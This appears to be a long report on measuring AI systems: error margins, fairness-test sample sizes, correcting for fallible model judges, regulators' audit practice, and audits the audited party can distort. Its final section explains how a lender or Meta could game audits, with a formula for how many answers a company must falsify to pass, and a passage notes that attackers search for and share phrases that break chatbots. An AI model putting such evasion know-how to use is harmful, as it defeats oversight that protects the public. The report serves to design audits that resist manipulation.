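After the bank altered the incomes, the loan model was right on 810 of 1,000 loans. The standard error is 0.0124, so the 95% margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points either way.

This formula works badly on small samples and on results near 0% or 100%. A chatbot that gets 20 out of 20 right would score 100% with a margin of zero, even though it might get other questions wrong. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail data.

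The Wilson interval contains every true rate that could plausibly have produced the result. With z = 1.96, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

| Result | Textbook interval | Wilson interval | Bank's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan model: 810 of 1,000 right | 78.6% to 83.4% | 78.5% to 83.3% | At least 83% right |
| Chatbot: 12 of 400 wrong | 1.3% to 4.7% | 1.7% to 5.2% | At most 5% wrong |

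For the loan model, the two formulas agree. The true rate could be just above 83%, so the model has not clearly missed its criterion.

For the chatbot, the choice of formula changes the conclusion. If its true error rate were exactly 5%, the results of 400-question tests would have a standard deviation of 1.09 points, and the bank's 3% result would be only 1.84 standard deviations below the limit. That is less than 1.96, so the Wilson interval still includes 5%. The textbook formula uses the smaller spread that goes with a true rate of 3%, so it makes the chatbot look safely within the limit.

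The bank could instead use a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, because it only cares whether the error rate is too high. The chatbot's upper limit would then be 4.7%, a pass, and the loan model's would be just under 83%, a fail. Either method is defensible, but a bank that chooses between them after seeing the results can choose the one that gives the result it wants.

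If the chatbot's true error rate is 3%, the bank needs roughly 800 questions for an 80% chance that the whole two-sided confidence interval falls below 5%. It should fix that number in advance, because a tester who adds questions in batches and stops at the first pass is more likely to pass a chatbot by luck.

Error margins account only for chance variation. If 200 of the test loans were also in the training data, the interval would be just as narrow but centred on the wrong value.

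### How many applicants a fairness test needs

The loan system approved 62% of 200 men and 55% of 200 women. Both rates are uncertain, so the margin on the gap is larger than the margin on either:

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 200) = 0.096

The 7-point gap therefore has a margin of error of about 10 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 16.6. The true gap between men and women may be zero, or it may be three times the bank's 5-point tolerance. The ratio of 0.89 passed the four-fifths rule, but its interval runs from about 0.75 to 1.05, so the true ratio may be below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

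A sample's power is the chance that it will reveal a difference that really exists. If the true gap is 7 points, 200 people per group have a power of only about 30%. Testers usually aim for 80%, which takes

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.07² ≈ 770 people per group

The 0.84 corresponds to the 80%. That sample size is enough to show that the gap is not zero, but the bank promised to keep the gap within 5 points. To show that a true gap of 7 points exceeds 5, the bank has to detect a difference of 2 points. The same formula then gives about 9,500 people per group, which a small lender may never have.

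*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) sensibly proposes that the auditor fix the margin before looking at the results, justify it, and be allowed to report that the audit was inconclusive. The paper also warns that the confidence level of each separate interval doesn't apply to all of them together. If the bank makes ten independent comparisons, each with a 95% interval, the chance that all ten intervals contain their true values is only about 60%.

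### When a test finds no failures

Suppose the bank asks its chatbot 300 questions to see whether it ever reveals another customer's balance, and it never does. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean replies would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The bank therefore can't rule out a rate of 1%, which would mean 100 leaks a month if customers asked 10,000 questions a month.

By the rule of three, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. With no failures, the upper limit is about 6% for 50 prompts and 1.5% for 200. These sample sizes are reasonable for finding common faults but far too small to show that a serious fault is rare.

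The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 questions are 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the chatbot handles all the wordings of a question alike, the bank has only 30 independent trials and the upper limit is about 10%.

The rule also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones customers will ask, but attackers search for a phrase that works, then reuse and share it. A phrase that turns up once in a million ordinary conversations may succeed every time for someone who knows it, so the failure rate in the test is almost unrelated to the rate among attackers. For attacks, it is more useful to report how long skilled people searched for such phrases, what access they had and what they found.

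### Correcting for a fallible judge

The bank counted 12 wrong replies because a model judge marked 12 as wrong. To correct for the judge's mistakes, the bank needs its sensitivity, the share of wrong replies it catches, and its specificity, the share of right replies it accepts. Then

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 rejects 12 of 400 replies (3%), the estimated true error rate is 0.01 ÷ 0.88, or about 1.1%. At that rate, about 4.5 of the 400 replies are really wrong, and the judge catches about four of them. It also wrongly rejects 2% of the other 395, or about eight replies, so most of the 12 rejections are the judge's mistakes.

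Testers should check how a paper defines sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measures the share of correct replies, so it uses "sensitivity" for what the bank calls specificity. If the bank swapped its two figures by mistake, it would get an error rate of −8%.

The correction needs its own error margin, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are also estimated from the replies that staff graded to check the judge. Lee and colleagues' formula for the interval includes the uncertainty from both samples.

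| How well the bank knows its judge | Interval for the true error rate |
|---|---|
| Exactly (never possible in practice) | 0% to 3.6% |
| From 100 wrong and 100 right replies | 0% to 4.7% |
| From 50 wrong and 50 right replies | 0% to 5.5% |

With 50 replies of each kind, the corrected estimate of 1.1% is less conclusive than the uncorrected 3% seemed, because its error margin is wider. Almost all the extra width comes from uncertainty about the specificity. Nearly all the chatbot's replies are right, and the false-alarm rate applies to all of those, so even a small change in it affects the estimate. The bank's staff should therefore mainly grade right replies. Lee and colleagues propose using a small pilot sample to work out the best split between right and wrong replies.

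*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these results to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and included the uncertainty from the 164 pairs in the result. They had to assume that GPT-5.4 was as accurate on the 65,704 pairs as on the 164. The bank would make the same kind of assumption if it kept its old figures after the supplier updated the chatbot's model. That assumption could be wrong, because the new model may make mistakes that the judge is worse at spotting.

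A poor judge can make the correction useless. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the estimate becomes unstable when the denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is small. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, the denominator is 0.1, so a 1-point error in the observed rate becomes a 10-point error in the estimate.

*Catching One in Five* (2026), which concerns agents that carry out transactions for customers, argues that when a judge reports no failures, that result puts no limit on the true failure rate unless people have graded some of the same material. If they have, a version of the rule of three still works. For example, if a judge catches one failure in five and never raises a false alarm, the true rate after 300 replies without a flag could be as high as 5%, rather than the 1% given by the usual rule.

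### Errors that more questions don't reduce

A judge may also favour one system's style on every question. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this effect using nine AI models as judges, which scored answers from at least 42 systems on a scale of 0 to 5. Asking more questions reduces part of the error in a system's score, but only adding judges reduces the part caused by a judge's preference for particular systems.

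How much this matters depends on the questions and the judges. With six current models as judges, a single judge could reach the usual standard of reliability on three of the four question sets. On the fourth, a well-known public set called MT-Bench, a single judge could not reach that standard with any number of questions, and reaching it with 30 questions took five judges.

Asking a judge to pick the better of two answers, instead of giving a score, removed most of the problem, but a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Testers can deal with this by running every comparison in both orders.

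The bank's judge compares each reply with an expected answer, so its scores depend less on taste. Taste is a bigger concern when someone compares two suppliers' models on general quality. In the published papers where Anand could convert the scores to a 0–5 scale, the median improvement was 0.28 points, while the smallest difference the tests could reliably detect ranged from 0.41 to 1.24. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench were too small to detect reliably, though the sample is small and Anand used different judges from those papers.

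### Official guidance and common practice

Government bodies have begun to publish voluntary guidance on these matters. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes two things a single score can mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the exact questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind, and its interval is wider because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. A test can therefore show a clear difference between two models in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The bank needs the generalised figure, because its customers will ask questions that aren't among the 400 in its test.

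NIST also demonstrates a statistical model that estimates how hard each question is. On results from 22 language models, it gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions. The UK's AI Security Institute has a related method, HiBayES, for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Such methods group related tasks, so an estimate based on 15 questions about joint accounts can also use the results for other fees. This helps if the groups are alike, but it is misleading if joint accounts are a special problem.

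There is less official guidance on what to conclude from test results. In January 2026 NIST released a draft guide to automated tests of language models, which covers the analysis and reporting of results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, issued its own guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends using power analysis to judge whether a test has enough questions and checking automated grading against people's judgements, but it does not cover how to interpret results.

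Published research often omits statistical tests and error margins. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that their makers rarely did any statistical testing. Anand audited papers that use a model as a judge to compare systems and found that between 46% and 67% reported any uncertainty, depending on who classified the papers. Only about a fifth stated whether the researchers had repeated the evaluation. The number of papers audited is given as 227 in the audit's text and 92 in a table. When a supplier's score has no error margin, a bank can often calculate a rough one itself if the supplier states the number of questions.

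### From scores to verdicts

The tools differ in how far they turn a score into a decision.

| Tool or rule | Verdict | Who decides what is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | None | The company |
| Moonshot | A grade from A to E | The tool sets the grade, the company decides what is acceptable |
| Singapore's Starter Kit | Pass or fail, then a review of the failures | Mostly the company |
| China's rules for generative AI | Pass or fail, with at least 90% of replies acceptable in the main test | The state |

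AI Verify has "no pass or fail", according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*, so a buyer who receives the report has to know what a good score would be.

Moonshot's grades are easier to read but also easier to misread, because the person running the test chooses the number of prompts and an A may be based on only ten. Even if all ten replies are clean, the true failure rate could still be about 26%. The AI Verify Foundation advises users to apply their own judgement to the grades, but this is harder for a customer who sees only the letter than for the tester.

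Under the Starter Kit, companies set their thresholds before testing. If there is no obvious threshold, IMDA suggests comparing the application with similar products, its previous version, its underlying model or people doing the same job. A company may change a threshold afterwards if it documents the evidence for doing so, such as a new safeguard that catches the remaining errors. IMDA warns that an application can pass with 99% accuracy even if the other 1% of its answers are dangerous.

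Official pass marks like China's are rare. IMDA mentions that a regulation might require 95% accuracy in fraud detection, but names no such law.

### Whether pass marks should be fixed

A fixed pass mark leaves companies less room to be lenient, and developers know in advance what they have to achieve. But the mark means little without a sample size and a rule for borderline results. Even with China's minimum sample of 1,000, a service with a true rate of 89% would reach 90% in about one test in six, and one with a true rate of 91% would fall short in about one in eight.

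The outcome also depends on whether the regulator or the company bears the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator may reject a chatbot only when the whole interval lies above the 5% limit. A chatbot that gets 2 of 20 questions wrong has an interval from about 3% to 30%, so the regulator can't reject it, and the company has an incentive not to ask more questions. If the company must instead show that the whole interval lies below 5%, a small test makes it harder to pass. This second rule is more expensive for honest companies, but it rewards them for testing properly. It is the better rule wherever a failure does serious harm.

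The case for a fixed pass mark is strongest for faults that nobody should tolerate. IMDA calls these thresholds "hard-gates" and sets the limit at zero for known kinds of illegal content, such as material that promotes terrorism. Here too the rule has to set a minimum number of prompts, because otherwise a chatbot that is tested more thoroughly is more likely to fail. A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 replies has a 90% chance of passing a zero-failure test with 100 prompts, but only a 5% chance with 3,000.

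For most other purposes a single pass mark is too crude, because it treats a fee that is wrong by €1 and a leaked balance as equal failures, and a company can pass by choosing easier questions. As with fairness measures, a regulator could still require every company to publish the number of cases, the number of failures, the interval, the limit it chose and the date of that choice. The bank would then have to report both its loan model and its chatbot as inconclusive under the two-sided rule, and test them again with larger samples.

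## Inspecting the organisation behind the model

The bank's loan model was right about 810 of 1,000 past loans with altered incomes, and a statistician can calculate how much chance may have affected that figure. But if the bank's staff retrained the model the following week, the figure applies to a version that no longer makes decisions.

Inspectors therefore examine people and procedures as well as test results. They check whether the bank still runs the version it tested, who can alter the data, and whether anyone retests the system after a change.

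A system can also change while its model stays the same. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, gave US insurance regulators an example in August 2026, according to minutes from NAIC (2026), their national association. When the UK AI Security Institute tested advanced models on multi-step cyberattack scenarios, raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by 59%. This required no retraining, so a record of the model's version would not have shown the change.

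### Two of AI Verify's process checks

Two of the process checks in Singapore's AI Verify help show whether a test result still applies. For each, the company answers yes, no or not applicable, and can add an explanation.

| | Version control (check 3.1.1) | Trigger for a new review (check 6.5.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The company can record where a model came from, including its versions, settings, code and changes to data | The company can tell when a change to the system calls for a new robustness review |
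| Process | For each version, track the code, parameters, hyperparameters and source data | Set up a review process that highlights changes in code, inputs and outputs |
| Evidence | Documents that show version control and how much history the company needs to keep | Documents that describe the mechanism, such as a procedure manual |

Parameters are the numbers a model has learned, and hyperparameters are the settings its developers chose for training. For version 3.2 of its loan model, the bank would record both, along with the training program and the file of 40,000 loans. If version 3.3 then refuses far more self-employed applicants, the bank can find out what it changed and go back to version 3.2 in the meantime.

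A record of version 3.2 doesn't prove that version 3.2 is the one making decisions. An inspector can check this with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. If anyone has changed even one weight, the hash of the file on the bank's server won't match the hash of the file the bank tested. The AI Verify Foundation lists checking hashes among the evidence for a separate security check. Another security check covers the chatbot's prompts, which are missing from the list in 3.1.1.

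Check 6.5.1 leaves the company to decide how large a change must be to require a review, which is the hardest decision. A bank that reviews its model after every change to the code can answer yes, but so can a bank whose manual mentions "major changes" without defining them. A company can also answer yes if its mechanism has never led to a review, because the evidence is only a description of the mechanism.

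Inspectors should look closely at the answer "not applicable", since it removes a question. For example, one check requires a company to test a supplier's claims about accuracy if it uses that supplier's model. The bank can fairly answer "not applicable" for its loan model, which it built itself, but not for its chatbot, which uses a supplier's model.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

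ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. The organisation has to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, check whether its procedures work and correct them if they don't. An outside firm can then certify that it does so.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* includes a "crosswalk" that matches the standard's controls to AI Verify's process checks. A bank that has already documented its version control for AI Verify can look up the matching control and reuse the documents. The Foundation presents this as a cheap way for companies to demonstrate alignment with the standard. Alignment is a weaker claim than certification because a company can judge its own alignment without an outside firm.

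Even a full certificate covers only how an organisation manages its model, not how well the model works. The bank's loan model missed its accuracy criterion, but the bank could still earn the certificate if it recorded the shortfall, put somebody in charge of it and followed its own procedure for deciding what to do. A bank without such procedures could be refused, even if its model were excellent.

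The certificate also has a stated scope, so a buyer should check which departments and activities it covers. If the bank certified only the team that runs its chatbot, a loan applicant would learn nothing from the certificate about how the bank manages its loan model. Certificates for management standards usually last three years, with shorter checks in between, and the loan model could change many times in that period. Those changes are also the main argument for certification, because good procedures affect every later version and the bank's other models, while a test covers only one version.

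### The methods of state audit offices

State audit offices examine the work of public bodies and report to parliament. The offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK share a guide, *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, first published in 2020. The guide sets out the risks to look for and the questions to ask at each stage of a project, from its purpose and data through development to daily use. One risk is that developers concentrate on a performance figure and neglect the law and fairness. Another is that an agency without expertise buys a system it can't judge. Auditors can limit themselves to documents and interviews, or repeat the training and build alternative models.

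The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its own framework in June 2021. The framework groups 31 practices under governance, data, performance and monitoring, with questions and procedures for auditors. In 2024 GAO used some of these practices to examine the Department of Homeland Security's use of AI for cybersecurity, and found two problems that an accuracy test would not have revealed. The department's inventory listed two such uses, but one of them wasn't AI. For the other, which detects personal data, the department had not documented where the data used to develop it came from.

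### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* explains that audit offices had few guidelines when the Netherlands Court of Audit began to examine algorithms. In 2021 the Court wrote its own framework in consultation with government bodies. It then applied the framework to nine algorithms at nine organisations, choosing ones that were in use, affected the public and carried a high risk.

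The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. Those three are used to decide whether drivers are medically fit, match traffic fines to vehicle registration numbers, and check benefit payments.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
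| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses passport photographs | No way to verify the algorithm independently; no data protection assessment; no agreement on who was responsible for outsourced work |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checks whether foreigners are already registered | No agreement on who was responsible for outsourced work |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses claims for Covid support | Weak IT controls |
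| Benefits department of the tax authority | Awards housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Weak IT controls |

Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. This is an ordinary failure of IT management, and it undermines every other piece of evidence. If a bank doesn't know who can change its loan model, it can't be sure that the tested version is still in place.

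These findings concern control over the algorithms more than the quality of their outputs. The police failed to check for bias, which doesn't prove that their forecasts were biased. The housing benefit algorithm might have calculated every payment correctly. The audit can't show that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms are deficient, because the Court examined only nine and deliberately chose risky ones.

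The Netherlands Court of Audit recommended written agreements with suppliers, better IT controls, and regular checks for bias during design and use. It did not recommend switching the algorithms off. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, which left staff with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse. The minister responsible for digital affairs promised to tackle the shortcomings. But the Court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) described the responses of the police and the migration service as "particularly worrying" because they seemed at odds with the minister's intentions.

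Later work suggests that the problems went well beyond the six. In October 2024 the Court counted 433 AI systems that central government was using or had tested, 120 of them in regular use. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the government had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them. Only 5% were in the official register. The register now has well over 1,000 entries, but its length is a poor guide to what is missing.

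The Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) also examines three algorithms a year as part of its annual audit, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter to the Dutch parliament. For 2025 they included a police algorithm called iTrechter, which has its own section in a report by the Court. At that rate, the Court would need 40 years to examine the 120 AI systems in regular use, so the organisations have to do most of the checking themselves.

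### The French supervisor's two-part method

The ACPR worked with volunteer companies, including a large banking group that builds its own credit-scoring models, to develop an approach to auditing AI. *Gouvernance des algorithmes d'intelligence artificielle dans le secteur financier*, by three of its staff (Dupont, Fliche and Yang, 2020), proposes a two-part audit. In the analytic part, the auditor examines the code, data and documentation. In the empirical part, the auditor studies the model's behaviour, using explanation methods and two techniques that need only black-box access. The first is to run the model on benchmark data, and the second is to build a rival model, called a challenger, and compare the two.

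The bank's copying error, which left 200 of the 1,000 test loans in the training data, shows why an auditor needs both to test the model and to inspect the bank's files. On 1,000 benchmark loans that the bank has never used, the supervisor would expect the model to judge about 855 correctly, instead of the 880 on the model card. With samples of this size, chance could explain the difference. But the supervisor can compare the bank's training and test files and find the 200 loans that appear in both.

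A challenger helps the auditor judge whether the bank chose a reasonable model. If the bank uses a complex model and the auditor's simple formula is just as accurate, the bank has little reason to keep a model it can't easily explain. If the two disagree about 60 of the 1,000 applicants, the auditor knows which applications to read first. Agreement is weaker evidence when both models were trained on the same loans, because they have the same gaps.

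Dupont and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily on human oversight. A clerk may feel more responsible for a decision that contradicts the model than for one that follows it. The clerk then has a reason to approve whatever the model recommends, including its mistakes.

The 2020 document was a discussion paper, and six years later the ACPR was still developing its audit method. In July 2026 it listed four priorities: performance and robustness, explainability, fairness, and cybersecurity and privacy. It expects companies to acquire the staff and tools to prove that they meet the rules, while it checks that their risk controls work in practice. At the time, the French parliament had not yet approved the ACPR's role as a supervisor under the AI Act.

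### The US insurance regulators' questionnaire

In the US, the states regulate insurance, and their regulators have worked through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) to write a questionnaire about insurers' use of AI. Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began piloting it in March 2026, and the pilot was due to run until the end of September. Some used the questionnaire in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it out separately. Each state could choose whether to take part, because the NAIC has no authority to make a pilot compulsory (NAIC, 2025).

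The regulators first called the questionnaire the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and later renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that they changed the name to reduce confusion, because the questionnaire is neither a certification scheme nor a rating system. Version 5.0, a draft that takes account of the pilot, has four parts.

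| Part | What the insurer reports |
|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems and models in each area, such as pricing and claims, and a list of models |
| B | How it governs AI, including its dealings with suppliers |
| C | The purpose, limits, testing and last test date of each high-risk model |
| D | The types of data its models use, from income to social media, and which data came from outside suppliers |

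According to the summary of changes to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, the insurer must now give a document name and page number for its answers in one version of part B. An examiner can then compare the answer with the policy itself.

The questionnaire explicitly includes generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, so an insurer can't leave out a pricing formula on the grounds that it is ordinary statistics. Banks in the EU, by contrast, still don't know whether such formulas count as AI. Insurers also have to rate each model's risk before taking safeguards into account. Otherwise, a company could describe a dangerous model as low-risk because of a safeguard that nobody has checked.

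But the insurer sets the criteria for a high-risk model, and the answers to part A help the regulator decide whether to ask for the rest. An insurer that overlooks a model, or rates its risk too low, may never have to explain how it tested that model. Canada's questionnaire for government departments has the same weakness. US regulators can reduce the problem in theirs by setting the threshold for a "material" financial effect themselves, which version 5.0 allows.

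*NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) reports that insurance trade groups heavily criticised the project before the pilot began. Regulators were more positive, and Florida's representative called the pilot process effective. This is limited evidence, because the minutes record praise for the cooperation between states but don't mention any faulty model uncovered by the questionnaire. The regulators planned to publish another draft in October and adopt a final version at their autumn meeting.

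### A complete checklist and a faulty model

Suppose the bank answers yes to both of the AI Verify checks described above. Its records for version 3.2 are in order, and its manual requires a new review after important changes to code, inputs or outputs. On 20 November the team that runs the bank's website changes the income field on the application form from monthly to yearly. The loan model still reads the figure as monthly, so an applicant on €2,500 a month now appears to earn €30,000 a month, and the bank starts lending to people it should refuse.

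Every document is still genuine. The model file hasn't changed, so its hash matches and its version number is correct. The manual is sensible, but the website team has never seen it. An inspector who read only the documents would find nothing wrong, but the weekly average income in the model's inputs would show a rise of about twelvefold after 20 November.

An inspector who started from the bank's review reports would never find the new form, because nobody reviewed that change. A better starting point is a record that the model team doesn't control, such as the log of all software releases. The inspector can pick changes from the log and ask for the review of each one.

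The sample also has to be large enough. If 60 of the bank's changes in a year needed a review and the bank skipped six of the reviews, a random sample of five has only a 42% chance of including at least one of the six. A sample of 20 has a 92% chance.

An inspector can treat each of the bank's other documents in a similar way.

| Document | What to ask for as well |
|---|---|
| Version records | The hash of the model now in use, and a repeat of the October test from the saved files |
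| Manual for new reviews | A change that led to a review, and one that staff decided not to review, with their reasons |
| Monitoring dashboard | A past warning and what the bank did about it |
| List of people with access | A list taken directly from the computer system, to compare with current staff |
| Contract with the chatbot's supplier | The notice of the last update and the results of the bank's tests after it |
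| Policy on human oversight | Cases in which a clerk overruled the model |

Imsirovic recommended several of these requests to the insurance regulators and said that a dashboard is weak evidence if it never leads to any change. Imsirovic also told them that insurers most consistently answered questions about governance by saying that a human is in the loop. Insurers gave most of these answers in conversation, with little documentation to support them.

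The inspector should choose the dates and cases, since a company that chooses its own examples will pick good ones. Even then, records of human oversight can be hard to interpret. If a clerk reviewed 500 loan decisions and overruled none, the model may have been right every time, or the clerk may have approved them all without looking. The inspector can find out by adding a few invented applications with obvious errors, such as a monthly income of €30,000 for a part-time shop assistant, and seeing whether the clerk stops them.

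## Audits that the audited company or model can distort

Regulators usually announce their audits, and a company that knows which answers they will check can correct those and leave the rest alone. Similarly, an inspector who slips invented applications into a clerk's pile learns nothing if the clerk can tell which ones are invented.

### How Meta cleaned up the searches that regulators made

In 2024 Japanese regulators were unhappy about the number of fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both, feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2025), which draws on internal Meta documents, reports that the regulators were judging the company by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity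 names that Japanese users of the library most often typed to find scams, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent.

Within a few months, the staff were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and then none for four days in a row. A prominent legislator told the press that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Meta then built keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

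Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this was not misleading. The company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and Stone said that fewer scam ads in the library mean fewer on the platforms. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year.

The deleted ads did stop deceiving people. But if 10,000 scam ads are running and 600 appear under the keywords that regulators use, deleting those 600 cuts the regulators' count to zero and the total number of scam ads by only 6%. The fall in user reports is better evidence of improvement, but the figure comes from Meta and doesn't show how much the deletions contributed. The internal documents also describe the aim as making such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", which is hard to reconcile with Stone's account.

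### Four changed answers

Meta had to delete real ads to improve its result. A lender can improve its result more easily if the auditor relies on answers that the lender supplies. The bank's loan system approved 62% of 200 men and 55% of 200 women, a gap of 7 percentage points, which exceeded the bank's tolerance of 5. If an auditor sends the bank those 400 applications and asks for the decisions, a dishonest bank can report four of the refused women as approved. This raises the women's reported approval rate to 57% and narrows the gap to 5 points, so the bank passes without lending to anyone new.

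Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, prove that a company with a true gap *d* and a tolerance ε must change at least

(d − ε) × n

answers, where *n* is the size of the smaller group. This is because one changed answer moves the gap by at most 1 ÷ *n*. For the bank, the formula gives (0.07 − 0.05) × 200, or 4. Uneven groups make cheating easier still. If the auditor had sent applications from 360 men and 40 women with about the same approval rates, a single false answer would have been enough.

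One defence is to include questions whose true answers the auditor already knows. For example, volunteers might have submitted some of the 400 applications through the bank's website a month earlier. If the bank changes *m* of its *N* answers, and the auditor has *k* secret questions that each stay hidden with probability *q*, the chance of catching at least one change is

1 − (1 − q × m ÷ N)ᵏ

If the bank changes 4 of its 400 answers and recognises none of the 40 secret questions, the auditor has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of catching at least one change. If the bank recognises a fifth of the secret questions and answers those honestly, the chance falls to 27%. To reach 95%, the auditor would have to know more than half of the 400 answers in advance, and could then estimate the gap fairly well without the bank's help.

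A mismatch can occur without fraud. If the bank retrained its model after the volunteers applied, some decisions would change, so the auditor also needs to know which version of the model made each decision.

### An audit that hides its questions

Godinot and colleagues propose R²esPIR, a protocol that hides the audit inside a larger set of questions.

1. The auditor and the bank agree on a large set of applications, say 2,000, half of them from women. Either side can propose the set, and the other can ask for additions or deletions to make it more representative.
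2. The bank runs its model on all 2,000 and stores the decisions. It sends the auditor a digest, a short code calculated from the decisions, which commits the bank to them without revealing them.
3. The auditor picks 400 applications at random and retrieves only those decisions, in a way that prevents the bank from learning which ones they are.
4. The auditor calculates the gap and compares the answers to any secret questions with the known ones.

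Step 3 uses private information retrieval, a technique that cryptographers developed in the 1990s. Suppose the stored decisions are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor sends the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0, encrypted so that the bank can't tell the 1 from the 0s. The bank multiplies each decision by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results, which some kinds of encryption allow without decrypting anything. The encrypted total is 1, the third decision, and only the auditor can decrypt it. The calculation uses all four decisions, so the bank can't tell which one the auditor wanted. The auditor can also check that the reply came from the decisions the bank committed to in step 2.

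The extra computing is modest. One retrieval took about a thousandth of a second with 128 kilobytes of stored answers, which is far more than 2,000 yes-or-no decisions need, and less than four seconds with 8 gigabytes. These times exclude the preparation before the first retrieval. The bank also has to make 2,000 predictions instead of 400, which is trivial for a loan model.

A dishonest bank no longer knows which answers matter, so it has to change enough of the 2,000 for a random 400 to pass. Godinot and colleagues prove that a company can pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ if it changes

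(d − ε + √(2 ln(4 ÷ δ) ÷ n)) × L

answers, where *n* is the smaller group in the auditor's sample and *L* is the smaller group in the large set. The square root is a safety margin against an unlucky sample. For a 95% chance of passing with *n* = 200, the margin is 21 points. The bank would need to bring its gap 21 points below a tolerance of 5, which is impossible.

The theorem gives a number of changes that is sufficient but may not be necessary, so the bank might still gamble on fewer. The table shows the bank's estimated chances if the auditor has 40 questions and all of them stay secret.

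| Audit | Answers changed | Chance of meeting the tolerance | Chance of detection | Chance of passing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 4 of 400 | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| Hidden | None | 34% | None | 34% |
| Hidden | 20 of 2,000 | 51% | 33% | 34% |
| Hidden | 70 of 2,000 | 77% | 76% | 19% |

In the hidden audit, cheating gains the bank almost nothing. Changing 20 answers reduces the gap in the large set to 5 points, but the risk of detection cancels out the extra chance of passing. Changing 70 answers eliminates the gap but leaves the bank worse off than if it had been honest.

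Cryptography can't fix the honest bank's 34%. A sample of 400 is too small to measure the gap well, so an unfair bank often passes by chance, and a bank with no gap would fail almost a quarter of the time. The protocol also needs the secret questions. With only five of them, a bank that changed 70 answers would pass undetected about 65% of the time.

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models they had trained on three public datasets. The imaginary company wanted to hide half of its gap. The figures below are for audits with 50 secret questions.

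| People and groups compared | Changes needed: announced | Changes needed: hidden | Detection: announced | Detection: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card clients, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Twitter posts, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

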